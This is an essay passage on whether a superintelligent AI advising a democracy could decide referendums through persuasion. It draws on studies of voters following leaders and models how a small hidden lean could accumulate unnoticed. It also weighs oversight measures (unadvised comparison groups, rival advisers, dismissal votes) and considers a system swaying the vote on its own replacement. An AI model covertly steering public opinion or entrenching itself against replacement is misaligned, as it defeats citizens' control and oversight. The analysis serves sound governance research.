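Nobody has tested this with a superintelligence, but political scientists have studied whether voters lead politicians or follow them. A single survey is not enough to show which. In *Follow the Leader?*, Gabriel Lenz illustrates the problem with the American presidential election of 1948, in which Harry Truman sided with the labour unions. That October, about 60% of people who thought unions were doing a fine job planned to vote for Truman, compared with less than 30% of those who thought the country would be better off without them. Union supporters may have chosen Truman for his policy, or people who liked Truman because the economy was growing may have adopted his opinion of unions. The same doubt would arise in a country whose votes nearly always matched a superintelligence's advice.

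Lenz used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times. If voters lead, people who already agreed with a candidate on an issue should move towards that candidate when the issue becomes prominent. If voters follow, they should keep their candidate and change their view of the issue. Across elections in several countries, he mostly found that they followed. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, had already found this in four cases, where campaigns taught people what their party or candidate stood for and many then adopted those positions. Voters did judge politicians on performance, such as economic growth.

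A panel shows that people moved towards their candidate, but not whether they deferred to the candidate or found the candidate's arguments convincing. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) separated the two by working with eight Democratic state legislators from the American Midwest. The researchers first asked voters for their views, then randomly chose who would receive an official letter in which their legislator took a position they did not already share. A week after the letters arrived, the researchers asked for the voters' views again in an apparently unrelated telephone survey.

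In the first study, one legislator's letters made people about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him than people who got no letter. In the second, seven legislators sent some voters a letter that didn't mention policy, some a letter with a position and a sentence or two of bland justification, and some a letter with a position and proper arguments. The bland letters reduced disagreement by about 7 points. The argued letters reduced it by about 3.5 points, but that effect could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two kinds of letter. Legislators lost no detectable approval among voters who had opposed the position in the letter.

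These voters seem to have changed their views because of who was speaking. In the AI experiments, persuasion was attributed mostly to facts, but the speaker was a stranger. A system that people had trusted for years might persuade them just by saying which option it preferred, which is a good reason to forbid it from doing so. However, only 33% to 41% of the people in the first survey answered the second, and all the legislators sent their real positions, so we don't know whether voters would have followed the opposite positions too.

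Events in Denmark came closer to such a test. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, interviewed the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011, hoping that a party would change its position in that time. Major parties, including the prime minister's, unexpectedly backed a 50% cut to an unemployment insurance programme and later the abolition of a popular early retirement scheme. Their supporters' opinions moved about 15 percentage points towards the new position, compared with similar citizens whose party had not changed its position. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them.

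Those who switched had accepted one agenda and then its opposite within a few months, which is very close to ratification. But a 15-point shift means that most supporters did not change sides. If half the electorate supported the parties that changed, and nobody else moved, national opinion would have shifted by 7.5 points. The researchers could not assign parties to voters at random, so some other difference between the groups may have contributed to the shift, though the interviews before and after one of the announcements were less than two months apart.

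Leaders have more influence on some subjects than on others. *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014) argues that attention to an issue changes opinions that people have not yet settled, whereas settled attitudes tend to persist and guide their other judgements. *Party over Pocketbook*, a separate experiment by Slothuus and Bisgaard, found that parties moved opinion even on policies with large personal consequences, but did not lead citizens to go against their own interests. This gives some support to Schumpeter's exception for people's own money. The system would probably have more trouble persuading people to accept a higher bill than a new route for the pylons.

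It's hard to say whether the system would have more influence than a party. Danish voters had reason to trust their party on a new question because they had picked one whose general outlook they shared. Nobody would have the same loyalty to a public utility. But every Danish party had opponents who told voters that it was wrong.

### Measuring ratification

Leaders move some voters on some questions, so ratification is best treated as a matter of degree. Let d be the largest number of percentage points by which the system could raise or lower support for a proposal. If baseline support is b, the system could produce any result from b − d to b + d. The system can change which side wins if that range includes 50. Otherwise, the side that voters favored at baseline wins.

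The covert chatbot moved opinion by about 1 point, and open persuasion by AI has moved it by 10 or more, so both are reasonable values to try. The table applies them to some real votes, treating each result as the baseline.

| Vote | Support | Could d = 1 reverse it? | Could d = 10 reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce, Ireland, 1995 | 50.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Marriage penalty, Switzerland, 2016 | 49.2% | Yes | Yes |
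| Congestion charge, Stockholm, 2006 | 53% | No | Yes |
| Separate taxation, Switzerland, 2026 | 54.3% | No | Yes |
| Children's rights, Ireland, 2012 | 58% | No | Yes |
| Transmission line, Maine, 2021 | 41% | No | Yes |
| Limits on government campaigning, Switzerland, 2008 | About 25% | No | No |

A system with a reach of one point could have decided two of these seven votes, and one with a reach of ten points could have decided six. Famous referendums tend to be close, so the table overstates how often such a system could decide a vote. If support for the proposals on the ballot were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a reach of one point would decide 2% of them and a reach of ten points would decide 20%. On the remaining 80%, the public would be giving orders in the full sense. But people rarely hold a ballot on something that nearly everyone wants, so the true share for a reach of ten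 points would probably be higher than 20%.

These figures show how much the system could decide, which is what matters on Pettit's account. An accidental lean would change fewer results. If the system always pushed support up by one point, it would reverse only the votes with a baseline between 49% and 50%. Using a single value of d is a simplification, because the system's influence would vary with the subject.

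Repeated votes can extend that reach. Suppose the system's answers shift opinion by d points before every ballot on energy, and a fraction p of the accumulated shift survives until the next. After n ballots the total shift is d × (1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹), which stays below d ÷ (1 − p). If half the shift survives each time, the limit is 2d, so a one-point lean moves opinion by less than two points. If 90% survives, the limit is 10d, and a one-point lean moves opinion by 6.5 points after ten ballots and 8.8 after twenty. A proposal that had 42% support before any shift would pass from the sixteenth ballot onwards.

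An inspector could easily miss this. If she used opinion at the fifteenth ballot as her baseline, she would find that support had risen by only 0.2 points since then, although the system had moved it by more than 8 points in all. It is unknown whether 90% could survive. The effects of single conversations fade much faster than that, but the effects of educating a child or building pylons last longer.

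### Who decides which influence is good

Some of the shift that d measures would be welcome, so a country needs a rule that separates good influence from bad. Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that citizens cannot supply this rule by voting on it.

Baum discusses AI systems that follow the combined values of a society. Their designers must decide whose values count, how to find out what those values are, and how to combine them. They can't base these decisions on society's combined values, because those don't exist until someone has made the decisions. Baum extends the argument to manipulation, by which he means any act that alters society's combined values to suit whoever performs it, including moral teaching. A rule about which of these acts to allow will affect what society comes to value, so basing the rule on those values would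 be circular.

His most extreme example is a group that kills everyone who disagrees with it. If the AI system counts only the views of the living, it will find that society now agrees with the killers, and its method will not detect that anything went wrong. In a milder version, the public lives with the system's advice for years and then votes on which kinds of advice are legitimate.

One reply is that every democracy has this problem. Someone had to decide who could vote on the first constitution, a difficulty for which Baum cites the name "democratic imposition problem". People have still improved their constitutions from within, for instance when men who had the vote extended it to women. They could because no one had shaped all their values at once. Citizens who got their views on energy from the system might still have learned about fairness from their parents, and could use that sense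 of fairness to judge how the system had shaped their views. This reply is weaker the more of their upbringing the system has handled.

One of Baum's suggestions is a hybrid in which the AI system follows a fixed ethical standard and obeys society's values wherever they don't conflict with it much. His example of a standard is people's total happiness. This hybrid would protect the public from the worst results of a corrupted vote, but it would also let the system build pylons through a forest that citizens had voted to keep, if it calculated that cheaper power would make them happier. Popular command would survive better under a narrower standard that covered only the system's methods. Such a standard might forbid false statements and undisclosed tailoring, and keep every order open to repeal. Someone would still have to choose those terms, and Baum is right that a vote cannot make the choice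 neutral.

A vote could still provide some evidence about them if groups whose advisers leaned in opposite directions accepted the same rule, as with the two assemblies. But the groups' agreement could also come from something their advisers had in common.

### A comparison group without advice

To measure d, a country could choose some citizens by lot and keep them from discussing energy with the system for a year before the ballot. If 54% of the advised citizens then supported the network and 47% of the others did, the system's advice would probably have changed the result. Detecting a difference of ten points would take about 400 people in each group. Detecting a difference of one point would take the roughly 39,000 per group calculated earlier, which a country of forty million could manage.

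The comparison group would still talk to friends who had consulted the system. If they absorbed half of its influence, a true shift of ten points would look like five. Choosing whole towns instead of individuals would reduce this indirect influence, but people in the same town resemble each other, so the experiment would need many more people. Leaving people without advice also puts them at a disadvantage, and if the government let them refuse, those who agreed to take part might differ from everyone else. The comparison group would also still live in a country that the system had already helped to build.

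The difference between the groups would include the effects of both learning and any slant in the advice. A third group, informed by people or systems with no connection to the adviser, could help to separate the two. If this group voted like the advised citizens, the adviser had probably just taught people about the network. If it voted like the uninformed group, the inspectors would have good reason to look for slant.

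Replacing the national result with the comparison group's would be a mistake, since the group's members might have voted no because they had never heard that power cuts would become rarer. A large gap between the two results could instead lead to a public explanation and a second vote some months later. The country would have to agree beforehand on how large a gap would trigger a second vote, so that the losing side could not pick a figure afterwards.

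### Rival advisers

A country could also make d smaller by having competing systems advise the public. Suppose two systems could each move their own users by ten points, in opposite directions. If each advised half the voters, their effects would cancel. If one advised 60% and the other 40%, the first would shift the national vote by 6 points and the second would shift it back by 4, leaving a net shift of 2. Competition could also bring out more evidence, as the models of rival persuaders predict.

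If both advisers leaned the same way, the country would be back to ten points. Separate ownership does not prevent this, since the four Dutch chatbots had different owners and still favoured the same two parties. The builders would need different training data and methods, and could not train one adviser on the other's answers. Inspectors could then test both on a large set of old questions whose answers are now known. If each adviser got 10% wrong and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If both were wrong on 8%, they would share most of their errors, and having two advisers would be little different from having one. The test would not cover questions of value, which have no answer to check, so inspectors would also have to compare which points the advisers tended to put first.

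A rival adviser also needs independent evidence. If the system alone had measured the strength of the pylons, a second adviser could do little except repeat its figures, so citizens would have to order the system to open its records and let others take their own measurements. They would also have to resist choosing whichever adviser agreed with them. Advisers that competed for users might learn to flatter them. If the public split into two groups, each content with its own adviser, people would no longer all lean the same way, but they would have learned little from the disagreement.

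### The power to replace the adviser

Schumpeter concluded that voters are better at choosing and dismissing leaders than at deciding issues. He defined democracy as a competition for the people's vote, and he excluded monarchies in which the king alone appoints ministers, even if the king is so popular that voters would reject any change. Under popular command, citizens decide the issues and the system stays in office, which is the opposite of what he recommended.

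A regular vote on whether to keep the superintelligence would rely on citizens' judgment of results, which they seem able to make. They can see whether their bills went up even if they can't assess a forecast. Lenz found that voters reward good performance and punish bad, and suggested that they may influence policy indirectly by removing leaders whose policies have failed.

This check has weaknesses even among humans. Nemčok et al. suggest that parties that cut welfare may escape punishment at the polls because their voters come to support the cuts. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a summary of Lenz's research, reports that how people fare in the six months before an American election predicts their votes much better than how they have fared over four years. A system that finished its most popular projects each spring would do well in an autumn vote, even if it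 had not planned the timing.

The system could also decide the vote on its own replacement if support for keeping it lay within d points of 50 percent. The country could forbid the system to discuss the question and leave that to its rivals, who would have their own interest in the result. Or it could replace its adviser on a fixed date without a vote, as some countries limit a president's terms. It would then sometimes replace a good adviser with a worse one, and the change would achieve little if the successor had learned from its predecessor's answers.

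Dismissal also requires somebody who can take over. Weber thought officials drew their power from knowledge rather than from being indispensable, but a system that ran the power supply could have both. Human engineers could once refuse to work for a government that ignored a vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect this leverage to vanish as machines do the work. Citizens could test whether they still had a choice by handing one region's power network to a rival for a month each year. If the region could not keep its lights on, they would learn that their right to dismiss the system was worth very little before they needed to use it.
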